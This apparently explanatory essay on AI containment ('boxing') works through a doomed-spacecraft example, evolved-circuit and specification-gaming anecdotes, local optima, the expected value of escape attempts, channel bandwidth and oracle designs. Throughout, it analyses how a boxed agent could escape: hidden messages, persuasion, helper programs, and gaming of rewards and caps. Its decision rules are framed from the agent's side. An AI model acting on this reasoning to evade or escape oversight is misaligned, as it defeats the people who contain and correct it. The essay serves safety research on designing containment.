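If the designers find out about the cargo, they can weld the hatch shut. Suppose the craft's goal is to take photographs, at a rate of one per second until it crashes, or for much longer if it survives. Its best plans might then look like this:

| Plan | Outcome | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Throw out the cargo and brake | Stops short of the wall | 5,000 |
| Throw out the landing legs, a quarter of its mass, and steer | Passes the edge | 4,000 |
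| Vent the coolant and steer | Passes the edge, then overheats | 500 |
| Brake as hard as possible | Hits the wall after 13.8 seconds | 13 |
| Steer for the edge | Hits the wall after 11.1 seconds | 11 |

If the designers weld the hatch shut, the craft jettisons its landing legs. If they also bolt the legs on, it vents its coolant. It chooses a plan that ends in a crash only after they have sealed the coolant valve as well.

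Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". He was thinking mainly of designers who notice that an AI favors a harmful plan and add a penalty or rule against it. The AI still has the same goal, so it turns to the best remaining plan, which is often very similar to the one they ruled out.

The pattern is worse for a fatal box than for most kinds of patching. A programmer can watch a program misbehave, fix it and run it again, but designers who discover the landing-leg plan by watching the craft carry it out have already lost the craft.

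It isn't inevitable, however, because it requires good plans close to the blocked one. If the cargo were the only thing on board that could save the craft, one weld would be enough. Designers can also change what counts as a good plan. An agent that scores only the photographs it takes in the next ten seconds would get 10 from every plan in the table, and would have no reason to prefer an escape to a crash. But the box would then depend on the agent having that particular goal, and it was supposed to work with any goal.

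### Tools, helpers and learning

Even a complete list of what an agent can do now may be a poor guide to what it will be able to do later. *Steering systems*, an essay on AI risk, describes a planning system with a component that predicts the state of the world after each action and the actions that will then be available. The imagined system starts with the functions of a tool for controlling a web browser. After each step, its planner chooses from the new set of actions.

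A single general-purpose command can make the starting list almost meaningless. Suppose one of the craft's ten commands is "run this program", where a program is 20 instructions long and there are ten choices for each instruction. That command covers $10^{20}$ different programs, even though it correctly counts as only one of the ten commands on the list.

Helpers extend the set in the same way, because each one adds everything it can do. If the craft can start a repair robot, it can also use the robot to do whatever the robot can do with a wrench. People can be helpers too, which is one reason to limit communication.

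*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a fictional language model that can only produce text. A user asks it for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model replies with a short script that prompts the same model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and then runs the code. The model doesn't want anything and has no long-term plan. It produces the script because the script is a good answer to the question.

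The user in the story decides not to run the script, and the essay then imagines what might have happened if they had. Because the story is fiction, it isn't evidence about how a real model would behave. But it does show that "it can only output text" precisely describes the model's commands, while their effects depend almost entirely on the person or system that receives the text.

Unlike tools and helpers, learning doesn't make the craft's engine stronger, but it can teach the agent what its existing commands do. An agent that has never opened the hatch while braking may not know that the cargo would slide out, but it would know after one practice flight. The plan was already in $\Pi$ before that flight, so learning doesn't violate premise 4. It does make a violation of premise 5 more dangerous, because the agent becomes more likely to find what the designers missed.

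Building a tool doesn't violate premise 4 either, since the plan to build it was already in $\Pi$. The premise fails only when someone else adds something, such as a software update or a new attachment.

### Circuits that used the whole room

Some of the best evidence about unlisted effects comes from experiments in the 1990s and early 2000s, in which researchers used evolutionary algorithms to design electronic circuits. An evolutionary algorithm randomly varies a set of candidates, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats this many times. It has no built-in knowledge of how a circuit should work.

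*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment on a chip that software can rewire. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using only a 10-by-10 block of cells in one corner of the chip and no clock. This was difficult because each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, and the tones' cycles are about 100,000 times longer.

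A string of 1,800 bits completely determined the wiring of those cells, so the list of possible commands was exact, with $2^{1800}$ entries. Thompson could let the algorithm try any of them because no setting could damage the chip.

The algorithm kept a population of 50 circuits. It scored each one by playing it five half-second bursts of each tone and comparing the outputs. The best circuit did what Thompson wanted by about generation 3,500, except for a few stray spikes that were gone by generation 4,100. He stopped after about 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

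He then tried to find out which parts of the circuit mattered. Only about half of the cells and wires had a connected path to the output. He also looked for the largest group of cells he could hold constant without worsening the circuit's performance. Some cells outside this group had no connected path to the output. Thompson suggested that they might affect their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Either way, they contributed to the result through effects that don't appear on the wiring diagram.

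*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an even stranger result. Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm. An ordinary oscillator keeps time with a capacitor, but he supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. In ten of 20 runs, the algorithm produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

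Some other circuits scored well but didn't oscillate steadily when the researchers examined them. The algorithm had used the transistors and switches Layzell supplied to make radio receivers, which amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The test sampled the output for 2 milliseconds, and the signals stayed steady long enough to score well.

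Other circuits depended on equipment in the room. Some from earlier experiments worked only while attached to the oscilloscope measuring them, because current flowed to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell conclude that a simulation allows only the interactions the experimenter thought relevant and specified in advance, while a real circuit has no such limit. When they simulated their evolved oscillators, the simulated versions failed to oscillate, even though the simulation included all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuit. The same problem applies to boxes, because a proof that a craft must crash covers only the interactions that somebody put into the model.

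These results may not carry over to a doomed agent. Thompson's algorithm ran about 250,000 tests on the real chip, at around five seconds each, whereas a craft ten seconds from a wall gets one attempt. The agent would have to know about the useful effect already or work it out by reasoning, and an evolutionary algorithm does neither.

The unlisted effects were also fragile. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors in one of their oscillators with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. An agent that relies on such effects to survive may well fail. But even an unreliable escape contradicts the designers' guarantee that no escape exists.

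### Robots, games and current models

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes about such surprises, also describes Thompson's circuit. It adds that the circuit worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on the quirks of one chip. Three of the anecdotes involve limits much like those in the boxing argument.

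In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it couldn't open or close. They expected the arm to push a small box around clumsily. Instead, the algorithm found a way to hit the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers apart and lodged between them, letting the arm carry it. In another experiment, a simulated arm took five times as long as usual to learn to reach its targets. The researchers discovered that its main motor wasn't working. The arm had been turning by moving its elbow slowly one way and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot around. Both arms regained a lost ability through a side effect of the parts that still worked.

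The remaining case involves a limit on fuel, here processor time. GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolution, had a cap on how much processor time its programs could use. It produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so never reached the cap. A fuel limit of this kind can't end an agent that does nothing.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 more recent cases, mostly from systems that learn by trial and error. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers could apply a force to their own bodies. The designers meant this for running, but it worked whether or not a seeker was touching the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto boxes and "surf" them to the hiders' shelters. Applying the force was on the list of permitted actions, but it also moved whatever the seeker was standing on.

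In a project based on the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area where the researchers' software controlled them. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over and won the battles for them. The researchers saw scores rising and assumed that the agents were learning to fight. Nobody had thought of the built-in AI as something the agents could use.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that people can rely less on typical constraints as optimizers become more capable. Their anecdotes make this plausible but can't establish it, because nobody counted the projects in which nothing surprising happened. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 that researchers had submitted because they were surprising. Algorithms also often do exactly what people want, as when Layzell's 20 runs produced ten ordinary oscillators. Many of the anecdotes involve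 simulator bugs, which a physical craft can't exploit.

An agent may also plan an escape that works only in its model of the world. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. The agent found ways of moving that kept monsters from shooting and put out fireballs as they formed. These tricks exploited errors in the imitation and would have failed in the real game. A doomed craft that plans with a faulty model of itself could make the same kind of mistake and crash while trying to escape.

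Unintended solutions still seem to be common in current models. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, estimates how long a task would take a skilled person if a model has a 50% chance of completing it. In June 2026, it estimated 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR warned that neither number was robust, so the gap shouldn't be treated as a measure of how much the model cheats, but the estimate still changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating is counted. Also in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems during tests.

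### When a list is enough

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research takes a much more favorable view of lists. He points out that nobody can observe the full state of the world or say exactly which states would lead to a catastrophe, but developers define an agent's action set when they build it, and its actions are directly observable. He therefore wants regulators to set limits on actions.

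Under his proposal, developers would exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves and describe the rest to regulators. They would also limit how many actions the agent can take before a person steps in. If experience shows that all sequences of up to $T - 1$ actions carry very little risk, the agent may take $T$ in a row.

This position is strong as far as commands go. Software can log every command, refuse any that isn't on the list and stop accepting them at the limit, and an outside inspector can check that it does. Osogami also doesn't assume that a list of safe actions makes an agent safe. He wants a limit on length because thousands of individually harmless actions might add up to something terrible. He also says that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its action set is too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each action is safe. That would probably rule out a craft with a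 "run this program" command.

Osogami's rule for extending sequences is less help to the designer of a fatal box. Neither opening the hatch nor braking saves the craft on its own, but a sequence of two commands does, so a designer who tested only single commands would have reason to think the craft was still doomed. Testing every sequence soon becomes impractical, since ten commands make 100 sequences of two, a million sequences of six and ten billion sequences of ten. Osogami offers the rule as a starting point for keeping risk low, which is a more modest aim than proving that no sequence leads to survival.

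A limit on the number of commands could also serve as a kind of fuel limit that designers can measure exactly. An agent allowed 100 commands will never issue a 101st, but if its 99th starts a program on another machine, that program may keep running after the agent has used up its allowance.

In a few systems, a list of commands settles what can happen. The legal moves in a chess position are a complete list, and the rules define exactly what each move does to the board. In some positions, one can therefore prove that White will lose whatever it plays, and a stronger player of White won't find a way out. The proof covers only the game, not the computer choosing the moves, which also uses electricity and gives off heat.

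The list is already less certain for software with more complicated rules. Lehman and colleagues describe an algorithm that found an unknown bug in Q\*bert, an arcade game that people had been playing for decades. When the algorithm completed the first level in a particular way, the game kept awarding points instead of moving on to the next level. The record score for a learning algorithm rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

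A physical box can survive some omissions if the unlisted effects are too weak or too slow to matter. For the doomed craft, this depends heavily on how close to the wall it starts:

| Distance from the wall at the start | Share of its mass the craft must throw out to survive |
|---|---|
| 1,000 m | About 20% |
| 500 m | 60% |
| 200 m | 84% |

At 200 m, the designers don't need to list every hatch, bolt and valve. If they know the craft can't shed more than half its mass by any means, they know it can't save itself by getting lighter. They would still have to consider other help, such as a push from outside, but that help would have to be very strong and arrive within about two seconds.

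A list of permitted actions is most trustworthy for a simple machine that has little time left and would have to cause a large effect to survive. It is much less trustworthy for a software agent with an internet connection, several days to run and permission to execute its own programs. Such an agent has time to experiment, each new tool may lead to others, and a few lines of text may be enough to start a copy of it somewhere else.

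## Local optima and the ways out of them

An agent may have a way to survive and never find it. It might settle on a plan that ends in a crash because every small change to that plan looks worse. Such a plan is a local optimum, and some people have hoped to hold an AI in one. Whether that could work depends on why the agent's search stopped. It may have stopped at a bad plan even though better ones exist, or because there are no better ones.

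### Stopping early and having nowhere to go

The craft from the earlier example, with a 10 m/s² engine and 60 m/s of fuel, has to move 300 m sideways to get past the edge of the wall. In this example, each plan fires the engine in one fixed direction until the tank is empty, and the craft scores a plan by how long it would keep the craft running. The craft starts with a plan to brake straight backward, then simulates tilting the thrust a little to one side.

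| Tilt from straight backward | Sideways shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 m | Hits the wall after 20.5 seconds |
| 5° | 91 m | Hits the wall after 20.4 seconds |
| 10° | 178 m | Hits the wall after 20.1 seconds |
| 15° | 259 m | Hits the wall after 19.6 seconds |
| 20° | 329 m | Passes the edge |

Tilting the thrust weakens the braking, so every small tilt makes the craft crash sooner. A search that tries one degree at a time and accepts only improvements will stay at 0°, and the craft will crash, although a tilt of 20° would have saved it.

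The original craft, with its 4 m/s² engine, also runs longest by braking straight backward, but no other way of using its engine and fuel would save it. An observer would see the other craft do the same thing, although a better plan would have saved it.

A craft that has planned badly can save itself by searching better. It could restart from a random angle between straight backward and straight sideways. About 80% of those angles clear the edge, so the chance that three random restarts all miss is less than 1%. It could also accept a slightly worse plan now and then. *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?*, a blog post, suggests that random noise might carry a search across a narrow, shallow valley. The valley here is about 18° wide and a little over one second deep. Or the craft could plan ahead by calculating which angle gives it 300 m of shift, regardless of whether the angles in between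 look worse.

None of this helps the doomed craft, because it needs a plan from outside the set it is searching, such as throwing out its cargo or getting a push from a tug.

Whether the craft is stuck therefore depends on which set of plans is considered. The designers may have proved that braking is the best plan on their list, but if the craft can also throw out its cargo, braking is only a local optimum among the plans actually available. The craft is then stuck only until it searches more widely.

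### How an extra dimension opens a route

Suppose an agent can adjust one setting, $x$, and its score is

$$f(x) = 11 + 24x + 14x^2 - x^4$$

This function has a low peak at $x = -2$, where the score is 3, and a high peak at $x = 3$, where the score is 128. A valley at $x = -1$, where the score is 0, lies between them. An agent that starts at the low peak and takes only small uphill steps will never leave it.

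Now give the agent a second setting, $y$, so that its score becomes

$$g(x, y) = 11 + 24x + 14(x^2 + y^2) - (x^2 + y^2)^2$$

When $y$ is 0, the score is the same as before. The table also shows what happens when $y$ is 1 or −1.

| | $x=-3$ | $-2$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $2$ | $3$ | $4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 0$ | −16 | 3 | 0 | 11 | 48 | 99 | 128 | 75 |
| $y = 1$ or $-1$ | −21 | 8 | 11 | 24 | 59 | 104 | 123 | 56 |

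From the low peak, the agent can change $y$ to 1, which raises its score from 3 to 8. It can then increase $x$ one step at a time, scoring 11, 24, 59, 104 and 123, and finally return $y$ to 0 to reach 128. Every step raises the score, so the agent can go around the valley even though it is still there.

The old peak is now a saddle point, shaped like a mountain pass. The surface falls on both sides along $x$ (the second derivative is −20) and rises on both sides along $y$ (the second derivative is +12). The only remaining peak is at $x = 3$.

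For the craft, $y$ might be how far the forward hatch is open. The designers may have studied only the row where $y = 0$ and correctly found a peak there.

An extra dimension doesn't always help. If the score were $f(x) - y^2$, moving $y$ away from 0 would lower it, so the low peak would still be a peak. Finer control over the same equipment may not help either. The doomed craft could divide its burn into a hundred separately aimed bursts, adding 99 dimensions to its plan, and still be unable to get past the edge of the wall.

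### Bypasses in evolution

Michael Conrad, a computer scientist at Wayne State University, called this kind of route an "extradimensional bypass" in *The geometry of evolution* (1990). He was writing about adaptive landscapes, in which each position is a possible set of genes and its height is how well the resulting organism fits its environment. Natural selection tends to move a population uphill, so the population can get stuck on an isolated peak.

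Conrad's formulas show how strong such a trap can be. If a population of size $A$ needs $n$ mutations to happen together, each with probability $p$, the time it takes is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{A p^n}$$

If the mutations can happen one after another and each intermediate form survives, the time is at most about $n/(A'p)$, where $A'$ is the smallest size the population reaches along the way. Conrad takes $p$ to be $10^{-10}$, so needing two mutations at once slows evolution by a factor of about ten billion. Waiting for simultaneous mutations would therefore take far too long, but a bypass makes them unnecessary.

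He argued that bypasses become more likely as organisms gain parts and the parts gain connections, because a peak has to fall away in every direction and each new dimension is another chance for it not to. But complexity has a cost. Conrad borrows a result from the ecologist Robert May, who studied systems of $m$ components in which any two interact with probability $C$ and average strength $s$. For large random systems, stability becomes very unlikely once

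$$s\sqrt{mC} > 1$$

If half the possible connections exist and each has strength 0.2, the limit is 50 components. An organism that can easily change into something better may therefore also fall apart easily. Conrad thought living things avoid this by having many redundant parts and many weak interactions.

He didn't think computer programs could do the same. A single change to a program's code usually breaks it, so he expected peaks separated by deep, wide gorges and called evolving programs by variation and selection unworkable. He was too pessimistic, since GenProg later repaired real software that way, but having many dimensions still doesn't guarantee a way out of a local optimum.

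Work on biological landscapes is similarly mixed, and suggests that some local optima have bypasses, but not necessarily all. *A framework for evolutionary systems biology* describes a population that reaches a local optimum in some dimensions and keeps climbing through others, passing one saddle point after another. This works only if the genes can vary in the right combinations and the landscape stays the same for long enough. *Predicting Evolution and Visualizing High–dimensional Fitness Landscapes* reports that evidence for multiple peaks and local optima has kept growing as researchers reconstruct more real landscapes.

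### Saddle points in neural networks

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, which can number in the billions, to reduce its errors. Because lower is better here, a local optimum is a low point with higher ground all around. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that the main obstacle is usually saddle points, not the poor local optima that researchers had long worried about.

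As a crude calculation, suppose that at each flat spot, every direction is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. Then half of the flat spots are low points in one dimension, about one in a thousand in ten dimensions, and about one in $10^{30}$ in 100 dimensions. Real directions aren't independent, but Dauphin and colleagues draw on similar results from statistical physics. For typical random functions with many dimensions, flat spots with high error are almost always saddle points, and the local optima have errors close to the best possible.

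Dauphin and colleagues then checked small networks trained on simplified images and found the same general pattern. The higher the error at a flat spot, the more directions led down from it.

They also explain why training can *look* stuck. Plateaus often surround saddle points, and ordinary training takes tiny steps on a plateau. In the example with $x$ and $y$, suppose the agent starts 0.001 away from the pass along $y$ and moves by 0.01 times the slope at each step. It gets 0.1 away in about 41 steps. If the ground curved only a hundredth as much, this would take about 3,800 steps, and an observer might well conclude that the agent had reached a peak. (Newton's method, which uses the curvature to take larger steps, has a stranger problem. It can move *toward* a saddle point, so Dauphin and colleagues proposed a version that moves away.)

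This is a good reason not to rely on a poor local optimum to contain an AI during training. It is weaker evidence about an agent in a box, because having more weights doesn't give the agent more actions to choose from. Billions of weights may help a network learn to fly the craft very well, but they don't make its engine more powerful.

### Could training hold an AI in place?

*The genie knows, but doesn't care* is an essay on the forum LessWrong about AIs that understand people's wishes without sharing them. In the comments, a user called broolucks argued for a helpful kind of trap. The commenters were discussing an AI that people train by pressing a reward button. Critics expected a sufficiently capable version to seize the button and press it forever.

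According to broolucks, the argument assumes that training produces a perfect reward maximizer, which is impossible in practice. Real training builds on whatever worked early on. If the AI first learns that reward means doing what people want, it will judge all its later options by that idea. It may understand that it could press the button itself, but it will see no point in doing so. Similarly, some people refuse a drug that they know would feel wonderful.

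broolucks also argued that any efficient learner has to ignore most of the possibilities open to it. It may write off the region that contains the best one, then build its intelligence on top of that mistake. It might even know that it was in a local optimum and not care.

One critic replied that this described a system that learns people's values, not one that maximizes reward. Another said that once an AI was smarter than us, it wouldn't stay stuck for long in a local optimum that was obvious to us. broolucks pointed out that existing neural networks get stuck early and never recover, but a critic answered that such systems are irrelevant because they never become capable enough to be dangerous.

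Distinguishing the training process from the trained agent's planning resolves much of this disagreement. Another commenter gave the example of a robot arm that writes numbers on a blackboard. People press the reward button when it writes a prime. Training adjusts the robot's internal model until the robot plans to put primes on the board. The training procedure is simple and doesn't get smarter when the robot does.

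broolucks is right about goals. Training can stop at "write primes" even though "get the button pressed" would earn more reward, and a brilliant robot has no reason to correct this. By its own standard, nothing is wrong. Training got stuck, but the robot isn't stuck at all.

The trap still has weaknesses. Commenters on both sides accepted that if training continues and the arm accidentally bumps the button, the reward will make the robot more likely to press it again. One critic added that a robot that understood how it had learned its goals might explore on purpose, in case something else was rewarding. broolucks also admitted that training could settle on a surprising goal, so the trap might hold a dangerous goal in place as firmly as a safe one.

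The critics are right that a goal-directed AI will drop a plan when it finds a better one. A robot whose goal is to get primes on the board will switch to a faster way of writing them as soon as it finds one, because that scores higher by its current goal. Their discussion includes a good example of how far from its starting point a better search can get. In 1981, a program called Eurisko entered a tournament in which contestants designed fleets on a fixed budget. As one commenter remembered it, the program won with swarms of tiny unarmored boats, each carrying one large weapon. The organizers redesigned the rules for the next year, and it won again.

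The claim that no obvious local optimum would hold a smarter AI goes too far, though. An agent can be better than people at almost everything and still have a blind spot, particularly if checking would take a lot of resources. Such a blind spot might well save a box's designers someday. But they can't know whether it is permanent, and further training or one lucky experiment could remove it.

To force an agent to destroy itself, a box must restrict the agent's plans. A craft whose goal is to take photographs will look for a way to survive, however firmly training has fixed that goal.

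### What loosening a limit is worth

How hard an agent should look for a way out depends on what it would gain. Economists measure this with a shadow price, which is how much more of its goal an agent could achieve if one limit were loosened by one unit. If $V(b)$ is the best score it can get with an amount $b$ of fuel, the shadow price of fuel is

$$\lambda = \frac{dV}{db}$$

Suppose the best achievable score is $V(b) = 2\sqrt{b}$. Then the shadow price is $1/\sqrt{b}$.

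| Fuel | Best achievable score | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 10 |

With 4 units of fuel, one more unit adds about 0.5 to the agent's score. With 0.25 units, an extra 0.01 units adds about 0.02, a rate of about 2 per unit, but a whole extra unit adds only 1.24 because each bit of fuel is worth less than the one before. With a score of this shape, tightening the box lowers the agent's score but raises the gain from each extra bit of fuel it can find.

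Only limits that hold the agent back have a shadow price above zero. The doomed craft hits the wall with fuel left over, so the shadow price of its fuel is zero. An engine 0.1 m/s² stronger would delay the crash by about 0.2 seconds, so if the craft values running time, it should value a stronger engine but not more fuel.

The shadow price can be misleading when survival has a threshold, as it often does. A craft with a 10 m/s² engine and 30 m/s of fuel can't get past the edge, but with about 34 m/s it could. If survival is the craft's only goal, going from 30 to 31 m/s has no value, while going from 30 to 34 lets it survive. Extra fuel above 34 has no value either.

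The shadow price is zero at 30 m/s because a little more fuel would not help the craft, although a lot more would. An agent that considered only small changes would wrongly conclude that it had no use for more fuel, for the same reason that a search stalls on a plateau. A designer who wants to know how strongly the agent is motivated to get around a limit should therefore also calculate the gain from loosening it a lot.

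### When a long shot is worth taking

An attempt to get out may fail and leave the agent worse off. Let $s$ be its score for staying put, $w$ its score if the attempt succeeds and $l$ its score if the attempt fails. If the chance of success is $p$, the attempt is better when

$$pw + (1-p)l > s$$

which, as long as success is worth more than failure, means

$$p > \frac{s-l}{w-l}$$

If an AI scores 10 for staying put, 1,000 for success and 0 for failure, an attempt has a higher expected score than staying put when its chance of success is above 1%. That threshold rises to 50% if staying put scores 500 and falls to 0.1% if staying put scores 1. If staying put scores 0, any chance of success is enough.

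The doomed craft is close to the bottom of this range. It can take 13 photographs by braking until it crashes. Suppose it could try an escape that would let it take 5,000 photographs if it worked but only 10 if it failed. It should try if the chance of success is above 3 in 4,990, or about 0.06%. A craft that is already safe and expects to take 5,000 photographs should be much more careful. If a risky maneuver would raise its total to 6,000 if it worked but cut it to 10 if it failed, the craft should try only if the chance of success is above about 83%.

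A box that dooms its agent removes the agent's reason for caution, because the agent has almost nothing to lose by trying to escape. This matters if the designers overlooked an exit that works only one time in a thousand, or if failed attempts can hurt people outside.

### Gambling for resurrection

Economists call this behavior in banks "gambling for resurrection." The term has for decades meant excessive risk-taking by troubled banks, and it is a common view in the banking literature that they do this (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*).

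Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has assets worth only 90. If it closes now, its owners get nothing. They could instead make a bet that has a 30% chance of raising the assets to 120 and a 70% chance of cutting them to 60. On average the bet loses 12. But the owners get 20 if they win and nothing if they lose, so it is worth 6 to them. The depositors, or whoever insures them, bear the losses.

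In a later paper, *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020), Ben-David and colleagues tested this with data from 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods that each included a financial crisis but had different banking rules. They found that distressed banks reduced their borrowing relative to their capital and became less risky on observable measures, so on average the incentive to gamble didn't dominate.

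This counts against any simple claim that desperate agents gamble. But the paper lists things that can weaken the incentive to gamble, including regulation, managers' own interests and charter value (what a license is worth to a bank's owners if the bank stays in business). A bank with a valuable license has something to lose, so $s$ is well above zero. A distressed bank often has some chance of recovering by being careful, but an agent in a dead-end state has none. The comparison also involves averages, which a few reckless banks may not change much, whereas one reckless agent may be enough to defeat a box.

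### Giving the agent less reason to try

Designers can weaken the craft's incentive to escape by limiting its goal. Suppose it wants ten photographs and gains nothing from any more. It can take 13 before it crashes, so escaping adds nothing. If it is only 99% sure of getting its ten photographs, escaping could add a little, but an attempt that might leave it with none would need a 99% chance of success. An escape that couldn't make things worse would still be worth trying. The limit works only if the craft can reach it without escaping. If it wants exactly 20 photographs and counts any smaller number as failure, not escaping is worth 0, so it will try any escape that might work.

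The AI could also have a short horizon. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested an AI that chooses whatever action gives the best expected result at some time $T$. Somebody asked what it would do at time $T + 1$, and the answer was that it would look ahead to $T + 2$, and so on, or that people could have it shut off or reset.

Suppose the doomed craft has a moving horizon and always counts the photographs it will take in the next ten seconds. If it starts by braking, the crash is 13.8 seconds away and doesn't affect its score. After four seconds, the crash is less than ten seconds away, so surviving would raise its score, and the craft still has time to throw out its cargo and stop. The moving horizon delays the motive to survive by only about four seconds. A fixed deadline would remove the motive to survive past that deadline, but it would also leave the agent with no preference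 about what it does afterwards, so something else would have to stop it.

Designers could also reward the agent for staying put. In the example with 1,000 for success and 0 for failure, a reward of 500 raises the required chance of success from zero to 50%. The agent must believe it will get the reward for staying and lose it if it tries to leave. In a dead-end state, it must also either receive the reward before the end or care about something that happens later. A fixed reward deters less as the prize grows. If success is worth a million, a reward of 500 deters only attempts with less than a 0.05% chance of success. An agent whose goal is to be shut down avoids this problem in a fatal box, because it gets what it wants by staying.

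Finally, the agent may not know that it has a way out. It can apply the rule only to attempts it has thought of, so a craft that has never considered throwing out its cargo will not weigh the odds. But it can also apply the rule to searching for an exit. If searching means giving up one photograph and finding an exit is worth 1,000, the craft should search whenever it has more than a 0.1% chance of finding one. If it has nothing better to do with its remaining time, it gives up nothing by searching, so even a very small chance that the designers missed something is reason enough to search.

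## Communication, and what makes a boxed agent useful

An agent that can talk to people doesn't have to escape on its own. If the doomed craft had a radio, it could call a tug, and the call would take almost no energy. Limits on the craft's fuel or steering wouldn't stop somebody else from using their own fuel and thrust to help it.

Let $m$ be a message and $\rho(m)$ whatever its readers do in response. Once the craft has a radio, each of its plans includes some reader's response, so the outcome depends on $\rho$ as well as on the engine and tank the designers chose. The designers didn't choose $\rho$ and may know very little about it. Readers can also forward the message to people the designers have never heard of.

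### Counting bits

Engineers measure a channel in bits. A message of $b$ bits picks one of $2^b$ possibilities.

| What the agent may send | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.6 |
| A probability from 0.000 to 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 20 yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| A page of 3,000 characters, using only letters and spaces | About $10^{4294}$ | About 14,000 |

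If the readers respond only to the message, an agent that can send $b$ bits can choose among at most $2^b$ responses, however well it plans. With one bit, the designers can consider what people would do after a "yes" and after a "no". With 20 bits they would have about a million cases to consider, and with a page of text they would have far too many.

A series of short answers can also carry a lot of information. Thirteen answers of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" can form about 1.6 million different sequences. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that such a narrow channel should greatly slow an AI's attempts to manipulate its keepers, but warns that each extra answer could carry another part of a hidden message. It describes limiting what people tell the AI as less promising, because the AI could infer a great deal from any question, and people wouldn't know how much they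 had revealed.

Counting the bits an agent can send measures how finely it can choose among its readers' responses, but not how much any of those responses matters. Suppose the craft's only signal is a lamp, and a tug's crew has orders to come if the lamp is lit. That one bit is enough to save the craft. If the craft instead fills a disk with millions of bits that nobody ever reads, it still hits the wall.

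### The price of silence

Designers could remove the radio, the lamp and the disk. The craft would then have no readers to help it, but nobody would see its photographs either, and there would be little point in launching it. (Even then, it might not be quite silent. If its battery lasts ten hours and somebody checks every minute whether it is still running, it can choose among 600 stopping times, which is about 9 bits.)

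Premise 2 is weaker once people act on what the craft sends. The limits may still determine everything the craft itself can do, but its readers can act on its behalf outside those limits.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, illustrate the dilemma with an AI that answers questions and is always switched off before anyone sees the answer. If its only goal is the reward it receives while running, it gains nothing by manipulating its readers or by answering correctly, so the system is safe but, in their words, "totally useless".

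A more useful output isn't always more dangerous, though. The two prime factors of a very large number may be hundreds of digits long and worth a lot of money, yet anyone can check them with one multiplication and ignore them if they are wrong. Advice on running a company could be just as long, but people would have to act on it to find out whether it was good. The proposals below all try to find outputs of the safer kind, or to remove the agent's reason to misuse the others.

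### Machines that only answer questions

An AI that only answers questions is usually called an oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that boxing an oracle is worthwhile even if it can talk its way out, because imperfect precautions still help. A good box would leave persuasion as the only way out, whereas an AI with access to a factory would have many others. But *Thinking inside the box*, the longer paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, concedes that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

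One precaution is to ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then check a random sample of the answers. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all correct, an error rate above about 0.3% is unlikely. That is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but less so about an agent that needs only one bad answer to get out. An agent that gives a bad answer once in 1,000 times, on average, has a 37% chance of passing the test.

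*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) suggests building oracles for a single domain, such as mathematics. Such an oracle's answers have much less to do with its readers' lives. The paper warns that a larger AI might still exploit flaws in the oracle to manipulate the person using it, so a narrow oracle is safest when no larger AI controls it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's own solution is the "counterfactual oracle", which answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer automatically. They call this an erasure. The rest of the time, it shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then shows people the answer. If $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer and $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward could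 be

$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2$$

The oracle does best by giving the value it expects $F$ to have if an erasure happens. Manipulating readers can't raise its reward, because it is rewarded only when no one reads its answer.

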